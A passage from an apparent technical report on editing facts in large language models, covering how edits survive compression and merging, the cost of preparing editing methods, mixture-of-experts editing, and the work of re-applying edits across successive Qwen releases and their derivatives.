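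*LadderEdit* (2026) also stores edits as LoRA matrices, on Llama 3 8B. With 2,000 zsRE edits, rounding those matrices from 16 bits to 8 lowered the average editing score from 0.94 to 0.93. This agrees with the harmless 8-bit results in the table, but the paper did not test 4 bits. *MobiEdit* (2025), a system for editing models on phones, keeps the layer it edits in floating point and quantizes the rest to 8 or 16 bits. According to the paper, even minor rounding errors in the edited layer can noticeably reduce editing accuracy.

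Unlearning has also become less fragile in at least one case. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) trains gates that suppress unwanted knowledge. On its main unlearning benchmark, the score was 0.770 at 16 bits and changed little with 8-bit quantization, whether the model was quantized after training the gates (0.762) or before (0.764).

### Averaging an edited model with its base

People also merge models by averaging their weights. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts by fine-tuning the feed-forward part of one layer, then averaged the edited model's weights with those of the original. They also discarded the smaller weight changes, so the merged model had a weaker and sparser version of the edit.

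Most edits survived. Edit success fell from 99.8% to 97.0% on zsRE and from 100.0% to 96.6% on recent facts from Wikidata. On deliberately false Wikidata facts it fell further, from 99.1% to 84.0%. This is some evidence that experiments with false facts overstate how easily edits with true facts are lost, although the datasets may differ in other ways.

The small losses make sense if most edits start with a large margin. Merging the edited model with another person's fine-tuned model would be a harder test, because it would also add that model's weight changes.

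### Choosing an order

For MEMIT edits and a mild format such as 8-bit or 4-bit AWQ, the evidence supports editing the full-precision model once and making the compressed copies from it. The measured losses are small, and this is much less work than editing each copy separately. The owner should still test the edits in each copy.

Keeping the edited matrices at 16 bits is a reasonable safeguard if the software that runs the model accepts mixed precision. In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT changed five matrices of about 59 million weights each. Storing those at 16 bits instead of 4 would add about 440 megabytes to a file of roughly 4 to 6 gigabytes. Another option is to include the edited facts in the sample text that AWQ, GPTQ and the pruning methods use to decide which weights matter. This would be easy to try, but Kolbeinsson and colleagues didn't test it.

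With heavier pruning, compressing the model before editing it usually preserved more edits, but the work then grows with the number of compressed versions. A model pruned by 25% and the same model pruned by 45% have different weights and keys, so each needs its own weight changes. An owner who offers both, plus a 3-bit version, has to compute and test the whole list of edits three times, and do it again whenever the compression settings change.

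## The work of preparing an editing method for a new model

An owner with three compressed versions of a model must set up the editing method on each version before computing the edits for it. For MEMIT and its relatives, this means choosing which layers to edit, tuning settings such as $\lambda$ and the length of the search for each new value, and computing the statistics $C_0$. For MEND and similar methods, it means training the editor. The amount of setup work does not depend on the number of edits that follow.

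### Computing the statistics

With the original recipe for MEMIT, most of the computing time is spent calculating $C_0$, which summarises the keys that ordinary text produces at a layer. According to Gupta and colleagues, the calculation originally used a sample of about 44 million tokens for each edited layer. On one A6000 GPU, each layer took about 1.5 hours for GPT-2 XL, 6 hours for GPT-J and 8 hours for Llama 2 7B. MEMIT edits six layers in GPT-J and five in Llama 2, so the totals are about 36 and 40 hours.

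Some of that time looks avoidable even with the full sample. Text passes through layers 3 to 7 before reaching layer 8, so a single pass could collect the keys for all six of these GPT-J layers.

Gupta and colleagues instead asked how small the sample could be. MEMIT's formula needs the inverse of

$$C_{\text{eff}} = \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{P} k_ik_i^T + \sum_{j=1}^{B} e_je_j^T,$$

where the $k_i$ are $P$ keys from ordinary text and the $e_j$ are the keys of the $B$ edited facts. Each product of a key with itself is a matrix of rank one, so the sum has rank at most $P+B$. If a key has $d$ entries, $C_{\text{eff}}$ has $d$ rows and is invertible only if at least $d$ of the keys are linearly independent. A single edit supplies one of them, which leaves $d-1$ for the sample. Each token produces one key, so the minimum is about 6,400 tokens for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J.

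They then ran MEMIT on CounterFact with different multiples of this minimum:

| Tokens per layer | GPT-J, 1,024 edits: efficacy | GPT-J, 1,024 edits: locality | Llama 2, single edits: efficacy | Llama 2, single edits: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum | 76.4% | 56.4% | 53.9% | 51.8% |
| 2 times | 99.7% | 74.1% | 72.5% | 53.8% |
| 10 times | 99.7% | 76.1% | 98.7% | 67.1% |
| 44 million | 99.7% | 75.7% | 96.6% | 60.8% |

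Using only the minimum number of tokens ruins the model. Most of the scores in that row are close to the 50% that meaningless answers would get on CounterFact. Twice the minimum is nearly enough for GPT-J, but Llama 2 needs more. Gupta and colleagues recommend ten times the minimum, which for GPT-J is 163,840 tokens, or 0.37% of the original sample. At the speed they measured, this takes about 80 seconds per layer.

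The largest apparent loss at ten times the minimum is in locality for single edits on GPT-J, which falls from 80.3% to 74.9%. The 80.3% is probably a misprint for 70.3%, because the overall score in the same row is the harmonic mean of three measures and is only correct if locality is 70.3%.

### Why ten times the minimum is enough

Gupta and colleagues found the factor of ten by experiment, but a standard result about random matrices helps to explain it. $C_0$ sets a penalty for changing the layer's outputs in each direction, and a small sample estimates some of these penalties badly. With $n$ independent keys of $d$ entries each, where $n$ is at least $d$, the ratio of the estimated penalty to the correct one lies roughly between

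$$\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2.$$

At the minimum, $n = d$ and the range is 0 to 4. The inverse exists, but MEMIT puts almost no penalty on changes in some directions that ordinary text uses, so it makes large changes there and damages unrelated answers. At $n = 2d$ the range is 0.09 to 2.9, and at $n = 10d$ it is 0.47 to 1.7. An error of a factor of two in one direction has about the same effect as doubling or halving $\lambda$ there, which is mild for a setting that people choose by trial. For GPT-J, the full 44 million tokens narrow the range to 0.96–1.04, but the extra precision makes little difference to the scores.

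Neighbouring tokens in real text are not independent, so the formula somewhat underestimates the sample needed. That may be why Llama 2 needed a larger sample. With small batches of edits and few tokens, Llama 2's matrix sometimes had no inverse, so Gupta and colleagues had to add a small regularisation term.

Their evidence is limited. They tested three models, dating from 2019 to 2023, and used only CounterFact's lenient test. They made edits singly or in one batch of up to 1,024, and left sequential editing and the effect on general abilities to later work. Sequential editing could well need a larger sample, because each new batch would make large changes in the same underestimated directions. An owner who adds corrections every week could use a larger sample as a precaution, since even a hundred times the minimum would take only about 13 minutes per layer on GPT-J.

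### A model whose matrix had no inverse

More text may not always help. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried ROME and MEMIT on two larger models in *Editing Large Language Models*. On GPT-NeoX-20B, the edited model gave the new zsRE answer in 99.3% of cases with ROME and 77.3% with MEMIT. On OPT-13B, the figures were 22.2% and 8.0%. The matrix for OPT-13B was not invertible, and approximating the solution by least squares gave poor results too.

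One possible cause is hidden units that output zero for every token. OPT's non-linear function turns every negative number into zero, so this happens to any unit whose input is always negative. The unit's row of $C_0$ then contains only zeros, however long the sample is. Yao and colleagues didn't check for this. If it is the cause, the kind of regularisation that Gupta and colleagues used on Llama 2 would make the matrix invertible, though the edits might still be poor.

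### Training an editor

Trained editors need more computation before the first edit. In 2023, Yao and colleagues reported that MEND took over 7 hours to train on zsRE and SERAC over 36 hours on three V100 GPUs. MEND also needed more than 60 GB of GPU memory during training. These figures are dated because the V100 was already an old GPU in 2023.

Once trained, an editor is very fast. Ten CounterFact edits to GPT-J took 0.5 seconds with MEND and 143 seconds with MEMIT. If MEMIT's time grows in proportion to the number of edits, MEND saves about 14 seconds per edit and makes up for seven hours of training after roughly 1,800 edits (ignoring MEMIT's own preparation). But in the same study MEND's performance had already dropped significantly after ten edits in sequence, so it would stop working properly long before it reached 1,800.

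Mitchell and colleagues point out that a trained editor is specific to its base model. For MEND, this follows from the input to its networks, which is the gradient for a particular layer, split into the layer's key and an error vector for its output. If the new model has longer keys, they don't fit the old networks. Even with keys of the same length, a separately trained model has its hidden units in a different order, so the old networks would apply what they learned about one unit to another. For a release that continues from the old weights, an owner could try starting from the old editor and training it for a shorter time. This argument doesn't apply to SERAC, whose components take only text as input.

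### The failed edits to a distilled DeepSeek model

Preparation can also go as planned and still produce edits that don't work. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng and colleagues tried to edit DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1. They tried three choices of layers. Two came from the settings for older models, and the third, layers 1 to 5, came from a new round of causal tracing on the DeepSeek model itself. These are the efficacy scores for MEMIT:

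| Layers edited | zsRE, 100 edits | zsRE, 1,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits | CounterFact, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 24.7% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| As for GPT-2 XL | 28.4% | 19.0% | 3.5% | 97.0% |
| As for Llama 2 | 28.7% | 31.7% | 0.6% | 97.0% |
| Chosen by tracing | 31.2% | 20.2% | 0.4% | 86.0% |

On zsRE, 100 edits added at most 6.5 points, and after 10,000 edits the model lost nearly all the correct answers it had before. Scores look far better on CounterFact's more lenient test, but 100 edits still cut the score on neighbouring facts from 83% to between 57% and 69%. Tracing gave slightly better results than the borrowed layers in one column and worse results on CounterFact. This fits the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit.

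These figures don't establish that reasoning models resist editing, because MEMIT barely worked on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct either. In the same study, its efficacy on that model after 100 zsRE edits was 55.3%, compared with 51.1% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit would be a better comparison, because it reached 98.2% on Llama 3.1. Cheng and colleagues write that it also performed poorly on the DeepSeek model, but they give no figures.

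The Llama 3.1 results also need caution, because they include two different zsRE scores for the same unedited model and a negative efficacy after fine-tuning, which is impossible. Still, Kolbeinsson and colleagues got 89% with MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, using batches of 50 facts and a different metric, so poor settings could explain much of the DeepSeek failure. Cheng and colleagues describe changing the layers but not $\lambda$ or the search for new values. They suggest that differences between GPT-style and Llama-style models may be responsible, but MEMIT raised Llama 2's zsRE score from 46% to 86% in their own experiments.

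Shared software can save some of this work. Yao and colleagues released their code as part of EasyEdit, an open-source editing toolkit, and Cheng and colleagues built on both EasyEdit and the original MEMIT code. The software ran on the DeepSeek model, but most of the zsRE edits failed. An owner should run a small trial with a strict test before relying on a toolkit's support for a new model.

### Other evidence on reasoning models

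*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) used the same distilled DeepSeek model alongside Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one experiment, the edits described whole events instead of single facts, and most methods that change weights did poorly with even one such edit. This comparison also included ordinary models, so the result is better evidence about complicated edits than about reasoning. The benchmark also tested the DeepSeek model on mathematics problems after 10 and 100 edits.

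A year later, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) still used this model for the same kind of test, on mathematics and science questions. So much of the evidence on reasoning models comes from one small distilled model released in early 2025.

*CRANE* (2026) studies edits to models that take images as well as text, including Vision-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Some edits destroyed that format, a failure that only reasoning models can have. Fine-tuning and LoRA changed the model deeply enough for an edit to carry over to new questions, but they also caused this failure. Methods that left the weights unchanged avoided it, but their edits didn't carry over. A reasoning model can also generate arguments against an edited fact that contradicts its other knowledge.

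Tests of the edited prompt alone could miss both problems, because they check for the new answer straight after the question. Preparing a method for a reasoning model should include having the model write full responses and checking its reasoning as well as its answer.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, divide the feed-forward part into experts. In *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) list GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 as examples. They know of only one earlier editing method designed for such models, MoEEdit, which came out in February 2026, six months after GPT-OSS-20B.

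Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, explain why older methods don't carry over easily. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$v = \sum_{n \in S} g_n W_n k_n,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $g_n$ is the weight the router gives to expert $n$, and $W_n$ and $k_n$ are that expert's own matrix and key. One fact now has eight keys, and the editor has to divide the correction among eight matrices. Solving for all the experts at once would mean inverting a matrix with 128 times as many rows as a single expert's key has entries. These keys have 768 entries, so the matrix would have 98,304 rows and take up about 39 GB at 32 bits per number. MoEEdit instead solves for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, and goes through them several times.

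An edit can also change which experts later layers use. Gu and colleagues compared the experts chosen before and after 1,000 edits, measuring overlap as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. With plain fine-tuning, the overlap was only 24% to 30%, meaning that three or four of a token's eight experts typically stayed the same. MoEEdit kept the overlap at 87% to 90%. Like AlphaEdit, it limits each expert's changes to directions that ordinary text barely uses.

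Finding those directions takes a separate set of statistics for every expert. Gu and colleagues used 100,000 samples. If these are tokens shared among the experts, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives about 6,250 of them on average, or eight times its key length of 768. That is close to the factor of ten that worked for ordinary models. But routers use some experts much less than others, and an expert that receives fewer than 768 tokens will appear to have unused directions that are merely unsampled. The same sample would give each of the 512 experts in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next only about 2,000 tokens on average.

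Maksimov and colleagues developed a faster method, MoTE, which inverts a matrix with one row per edit instead of one per key entry. Making 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B took 77 seconds with MoTE and 477 with MoEEdit, not counting the search for new values. MoTE still has to restrict edits to unused directions. Its efficacy on CounterFact was 97.0% with this restriction and 49.6% without it, the same near-random result that Gupta and colleagues got from too small a sample.

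Both methods also need different settings for each model. MoTE edits layers 3 to 7 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 to 5 in GPT-OSS-20B and 3 to 6 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its regularisation setting varies a hundredfold across the three models. Small differences in set-up may matter a lot. Gu and colleagues edited only layer 5 of GPT-OSS-20B and report 81.7% efficacy for MoEEdit with zsRE, but Maksimov and colleagues edited three layers in their own run and got 68.4%.

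MoEEdit also did less well on the newest of these models. Its edits raised zsRE efficacy by 34 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 17 points on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which came out in April 2026. The newer model has twice as many experts, and Maksimov and colleagues halved the number of passes through them, apparently from four to two, to limit computation. Gu and colleagues found that results improve up to about six to ten passes, so the weaker scores may come from using too few. Running MoEEdit on the newer model with more passes would test this explanation.

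## How the work multiplies across open-weight model releases

An owner who keeps one model for years does the preparation once. But developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, publish new ones every few months, and other people turn each release into thousands of derivative models. The Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a well-documented example and includes several of the models used in the experiments above.

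### Eleven releases in forty months

Alibaba published its first open models, Qwen-7B and Qwen-7B-Chat, in August 2023, according to Asia News Network (2023). The later dates in the table below come from Qwen's release notes up to August 2025, its newer notes up to August 2026, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The sizes of the early models come from Qwen's introduction to Qwen1.5 and from Qwen (2024). "B" stands for a billion weights. A name such as 35B-A3B means a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for each token.

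| Date | Release | Open sizes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Qwen | 7B |
| February 2024 | Qwen1.5 | Eight, from 0.5B to 110B, and a mixture-of-experts model |
| June 2024 | Qwen2 | Five, from 0.5B to 72B |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Adds 3B, 14B and 32B |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Eight, from 0.6B to 235B-A22B |
| July–August 2025 | Qwen3-2507 | 4B, 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B, in two variants each |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next | 80B-A3B |
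| February–March 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Eight, from 0.8B to 397B-A17B |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6 | 27B and 35B-A3B |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 | 27B and 2.4T-A95B |
| December 2026 | Qwen4 | 35B-A3B |

From Qwen1.5 to Qwen4, the average gap between releases was 115 days, with a range of 52 to 222. This list of releases is probably incomplete, because the release notes omit Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in Wu's experiments, which Stan (2026) describes as open in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

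Most owners would follow one model size, so they would face somewhat fewer updates. An owner who adopted Qwen3-30B-A3B in April 2025 has since had four chances to move to a newer model of about the same size, or roughly 2.5 a year. Qwen describes the 2507 models in its notes as updated versions of Qwen3, which suggests that training continued from related weights. Qwen3.5 introduced a new architecture, but the owner's edits are missing from both it and the 2507 models.

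### One correction on 29 models

Suppose the Qwen models name the wrong founder for a small company, and the company wants the mistake fixed in every main model from Qwen3 onward. That covers 29 models: eight sizes of Qwen3, six Qwen3-2507 models, Qwen3-Next, eight sizes of Qwen3.5, two models each from Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and Qwen4-35B-A3B. The corrected triple is the same for all 29, but each model needs its own test and, unless it already gives the right name, its own weight change.

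The number of files is much larger. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 66 models in the Qwen3 family alone, most of which are presumably base versions and compressed copies. Qwen1.5 also came as base and chat models, with additional copies quantized by GPTQ and AWQ. The compression experiments suggest that an editor could make the less heavily compressed copies from one edited original, so the number of separate editing jobs is probably closer to 29 than to the number of files.

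New releases don't quickly replace old ones. Lambert and Brand found that six of Qwen3's small models and their quantized versions had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, ten months after Qwen3 came out. That was about a fifth of all Qwen downloads that month. Automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly inflate download counts, especially for small models, so the counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Still, correcting only the newest release would leave the error in older models that are widely used.

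### More than 150,000 derivatives

Nobody knows exactly how many derivative models there are. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing open models, counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face's count was 151,448 by August, while Alibaba claimed over 300,000. Part of the difference may come from models shared elsewhere, since Hugging Face counts only models on its own site and Alibaba also distributes models through ModelScope.

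The number is also growing quickly. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, about 22,000 appear in the average gap between two Qwen releases.

Lambert and Brand define derivatives more narrowly, counting only those with more than five downloads and excluding models merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives across the main open families rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Qwen is therefore an extreme case, and the problem would be smaller for most families.

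Correcting a model doesn't correct the derivatives already made from it. A derivative made later from the corrected weights starts with the edit, but Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning can remove it, so the derivative's maker would still have to test whether the edit remains.

### Who could correct all the copies

Alibaba could edit and republish its official files, but this would only help people who downloaded the new version. The Apache 2.0 licence of Qwen4-35B-A3B allows anyone to modify the model and use it commercially, and Alibaba has no way to change the copies on other people's machines. A company may also serve a model to thousands of customers from its own servers, which Lambert and Brand point out can count as a single download.

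The makers of derivatives would have to correct their own models, because switching to Alibaba's new file would discard their fine-tuning. They also may not know that a correction exists. On Hugging Face, a tag on each derivative records its parent model, which would help somebody compile a list of makers to notify. The list would miss private derivatives, which are not on the site.

Downloads are so concentrated that corrections by a few hundred makers could reach many users. Hugging Face found that the 200 most downloaded models on its site account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. Small groups that compress and redistribute other developers' models also have a lot of influence over what people run. Correcting one popular compressed version could reach more users than thousands of edits to obscure derivatives.

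Correcting only the most popular copies works for ordinary mistakes, because it fixes most of the wrong answers. It works much less well for deletions, such as removing a home address, because a determined person needs only one uncorrected copy to find it.

### Half a million changed facts in five months

The amount of work also depends on how many facts need correcting. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, estimated this by comparing successive snapshots of Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. Their snapshots run from 1 February to 1 July 2024. They chose a span of five months to match a typical gap between major releases, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2. (Qwen's average gap is shorter.)

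WikiBigEdit is a dataset of 506,035 questions with answers, divided into eight time intervals. It was built from triples that were new or had changed, excluding ambiguous ones, such as those where the same subject and relation had several objects. A language model turned the remaining triples into questions.

Thede and colleagues tested five models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models failed about 82% of the questions overall, and between 80% and 85% in each interval. The overall failure rate amounts to around 415,000 facts, or 2,700 for each day of the period.

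These numbers measure changes to Wikidata, not changes in the world. Volunteers constantly add old facts to the database. One of the questions asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century, and another asks for the spacing of the rails at Tire railway station. A model that fails such questions lacks an obscure fact, and a newer model trained on similar text might fail them too.

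Outdated knowledge accounts for some of the failures. All five models did worse on facts dated 2023 or 2024 than on earlier ones. But only 10,409 of the questions have dates, so it is hard to tell how much of the 82% is due to age and how much to obscurity. The 415,000 figure is probably a rough upper limit for a general-purpose model. A company that edits a model to know its own products might have only a few hundred facts to edit.

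### Editing methods at this scale

Thede and colleagues then tried to teach the models these facts, one interval after another. They compared four editing methods against LoRA fine-tuning and retrieval, which stores the facts as text outside the model and adds the relevant ones to each prompt.

| Method | What happened as updates accumulated |
|---|---|
| ROME, R-ROME (a variant of ROME) and MEMIT | Accuracy collapsed within the first few hundred updates |
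| WISE | Accuracy sank to the unedited level within 10,000 updates |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Worked well for about 100,000 updates, then fell to the unedited level or below |
| LoRA fine-tuning with merging | Behind plain LoRA at first, ahead of it after about 100,000 updates |
| Retrieval | Near-perfect on the stored questions throughout |

The merged version blends the newly trained LoRA matrices with the earlier ones after each interval, using a weight of 0.25. It forgot very little, and training on new facts sometimes improved its answers about older ones. Averaging may work here because it limits how much the weights can change in any one interval.

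Retrieval was the most accurate method, almost three times as accurate as the editing methods on the questions it had stored. Answering those questions is close to a lookup, since the store contains the exact question asked. Reworded questions are a fairer test, and retrieval scored 78.64% on them. It scored 66.16% on questions rewritten in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a noir detective.

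Retrieval helped little with questions that combine two facts. One example asks which organisation the birthplace of Yasis Malih belongs to. Because the question doesn't name the birthplace, a search for similar text has trouble finding the fact about its membership. Retrieval found both facts for only 10% of these questions, and even then the models struggled to combine them. Answers to reworded questions about earlier intervals also got worse as the store grew, because the search returned more irrelevant entries. Retrieval at most doubled the time the models took to answer.

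The collapse of MEMIT and the 98.9% that Meng and colleagues reported for 10,000 edits to GPT-J come from experiments that used different tests and inserted facts differently. Meng and colleagues inserted all 10,000 facts in one calculation, whereas Thede and colleagues made their updates in sequence, so each update altered a model that earlier ones had already changed. Re-editing is easier than the first round of editing in this respect, because an owner who moves to a new release already has the whole list and can insert it in a single batch.

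Thede and colleagues also didn't test AlphaEdit, which caused only a gradual decline over 10,000 edits in Suresh and Hariharan's tests. Their results therefore understate how well newer methods work at moderate scale. But 10,000 edits is 2% of WikiBigEdit, and there is no good evidence that any locate-then-edit method could make the rest of the edits successfully.

### Estimating the work for each model

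There seems to be no published figure for the total cost of re-editing, but measured times give a rough estimate. For one model, the computing time is

$$T = P + Nt + (1-a)\,N\,(e+t).$$

The owner has a list of $N$ edits. Preparation takes time $P$, testing one edit takes $t$, and making one takes $e$. The new model already answers a share $a$ of the list correctly. The owner tests all $N$ edits first, then makes the ones still needed and tests those again.

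The estimate uses these values:

- Making an edit takes 14.3 seconds, the time that Yao and colleagues measured for MEMIT on GPT-J when inserting ten facts.
- Testing an edit takes 3 seconds, an assumed time for three short answers (to the original prompt, a rewording and a question about a neighbouring fact).
- Preparation takes 4.9 hours. This consists of 8 minutes for the statistics, using the smaller sample that Gupta and colleagues recommend, and ten trial runs of 100 edits each to find good settings. The number of trial runs is an assumption.

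The table gives the resulting GPU-hours for one model.

| Edits on the list | None known | Half known | 90% known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 61.3 | 37.3 | 18.1 | 8.3 |

Absorption matters most for long lists of edits. With 100 edits, preparation takes up nearly all the time, so it hardly matters how many of the facts the new model has already absorbed, unless it has absorbed all of them and the owner can skip preparation. With 1,000 edits, a new model that has absorbed 90% of the facts reduces the time by only 41%.

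Using the original 36-hour recipe for the statistics would add about 36 hours to every figure outside the last column.

An owner could also skip the initial test and redo every edit. Under these assumptions, testing first saves time if the new model already answers more than $t/(e+t)$, or 17%, of the list correctly. Testing first is probably worthwhile even below that threshold, because a model with fewer edits tends to lose a smaller share of them in later fine-tuning.

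#### From one model to the whole family

For a list of 1,000 facts, half of them already known, correcting all 29 models would take about 240 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $500 at an assumed $2 an hour. The true cost would be several times higher, because the estimate uses editing times from a model with 6 billion weights, and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has about 400 times as many. Mixture-of-experts models also need different editing methods. Even so, staff time would probably cost more than computing. If an engineer spent one day on each model choosing settings and looking into failed edits, the 29 models would take almost six working weeks.

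Applying the same figure to all 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face gives about 1.2 million GPU-hours, or $2.5 million. A large company could afford that, but no company can edit models it doesn't control or force their users to accept new copies, so access is a bigger obstacle than money.

The estimate assumes that the owner starts from scratch on every model. If old weight changes still work on closely related models, the edits could take much less effort.

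### What a new release absorbs

The share $a$ is the least certain number in the estimate. The models tested in WikiBigEdit answered 18% of the questions correctly, but that figure can't be used for $a$ because it includes old facts that the models had known all along. Thede and colleagues didn't compare an older release with a newer one, so their result doesn't show what a later model would learn from another year of text.

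Researchers could measure this fairly simply by putting the same 506,035 questions to successive Qwen releases and seeing how the score changes once the training data extends past July 2024. At one second per question, testing each model would take about six days on one GPU. They would also need questions about unchanged facts as a control, since newer models may be better at answering questions in general.

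#### Public facts

A new release probably absorbs a public fact if many people write about it, though the evidence is indirect. Thede and colleagues estimated how often the subjects and answers of their questions occur in a large training corpus, and found that the models did better on the more frequent ones. Page views for the matching Wikipedia articles showed no consistent relationship with accuracy, so public interest that produces little text may not help much.

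The answer's frequency also seemed to matter more than the subject's, perhaps partly because common answers are easier to guess.

A new model should therefore absorb news about a national election well, but a change of manager at a small museum poorly. Developers can improve coverage of rare facts. In its notes for the 2507 models, Qwen reports substantial gains in "long-tail knowledge" (facts that appear in few texts) but gives no figures.

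If a minister takes office a month before the training data ends, the data will contain a few weeks of text about the new minister and perhaps years of text about the old one. The new release might still give the old minister's name, and the owner would have to apply the edit again.

#### Private facts, local policies and deletions

The value of $a$ is essentially zero for private facts, such as a company's internal telephone numbers or the name of an unannounced product, and for local policies that differ from general practice. For example, a hospital might edit a model to give a maximum dose below the national guideline. It would have to repeat the edit for every new release, because each one will have learned the national figure.

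The training that teaches a new release recent news can also undo deletions. A release trained on web text may relearn a deleted home address if the page is still online. Deletions also take longer to test than the estimate assumes, because the owner has to try many ways of extracting the information, and three short prompts would be far too few.

Suppose 600 of an owner's 1,000 edits are public news and 400 are private facts, local policies and deletions. If a new release already answers correctly for 90% of the news edits and none of the others, the owner has 460 edits left to make, and the whole job takes 8.0 hours instead of 10.6. If the owner then removes the 540 absorbed edits, the list for the following release starts with the remaining 460, and new training data won't supply 400 of those. Absorption therefore shortens the list a lot the first time and much less after that, unless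 the owner keeps adding news.

#### Edits that have gone out of date

A failed test doesn't always mean the owner should repeat an edit. Suppose an edit from March names a minister who resigned in July. A release trained on text from August may correctly name the successor and therefore fail the test. Repeating the edit would then replace a correct answer with an outdated one.

Owners should therefore check which is right whenever a new model disagrees with the list. For public facts, a comparison of Wikidata snapshots like the one used to build WikiBigEdit could automate part of this check. It would also help to store a date and a source with every edit, and to review the oldest entries first. The estimate above does not include any of this work.

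### Waiting for the next release instead

Frequent releases are also an argument against editing. If a new Qwen model comes out every four months and already knows the news, an owner could tolerate a few wrong answers until the next release and never maintain a list of edits. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, which gives this argument some support, because people who change models that often get little benefit from lasting edits.

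The argument is convincing for widely reported facts, as long as the owner moves to new releases promptly and mistakes in the meantime do little harm. For example, if a hobbyist's chatbot names last year's champion, spending 5 hours on preparation to correct a few dozen news items is probably a waste.

It is weaker for people who depend on a particular size. The release notes list no new Qwen model smaller than 27B between March and August 2026, and the first open Qwen4 model has 35 billion weights. Somebody running Qwen3.5-4B on a laptop has waited nine months for a successor, though smaller Qwen4 models may follow. At the large end, Stan reports that Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. Owners who edited the open Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B can use Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's service, but they can't put their edits into its weights.

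Derivative models also inherit outdated knowledge from their base. A model fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B today still has the knowledge Qwen3 had in April 2025, apart from anything in the new training data. To benefit from a newer base's knowledge, its maker would have to repeat the fine-tuning on that base, then test the result on both the original task and the edits.

Frequent releases increase the editing work for private facts, because new models don't absorb them. An owner with 1,000 private facts who had followed every update of the 30B-A3B line would have spent about 10.6 GPU-hours on each update, or 26 GPU-hours a year. Moving to every second release would halve the yearly total, but the owner would run an older model between updates and, if the list also contained public news, would need to edit in more of that news.

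## Carrying weight changes over to a newer release

An owner who moves to a new release could add the old weight change to the new model's matrices before editing anything again. The addition takes seconds, while making 1,000 fresh edits takes up to 10.6 GPU-hours per model by the estimate above. Nobody seems to have published a test of this with factual edits. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning, where researchers have moved much larger weight changes between releases, with widely varying results.

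### Instruction tuning moved between Llama 3.0 and 3.1

Meta published Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B as base models and as instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the base weights from the instruction-tuned weights of each release to get a diff vector ($\tau_{3.0}$ and $\tau_{3.1}$). They then added $\tau_{3.0}$ to the Llama 3.1 base model and $\tau_{3.1}$ to the Llama 3.0 base model, without further training. The table gives accuracy in percent on tests of mathematics (GSM8K, MATH), science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval).

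| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + $\tau_{3.0}$ | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + $\tau_{3.1}$ | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |

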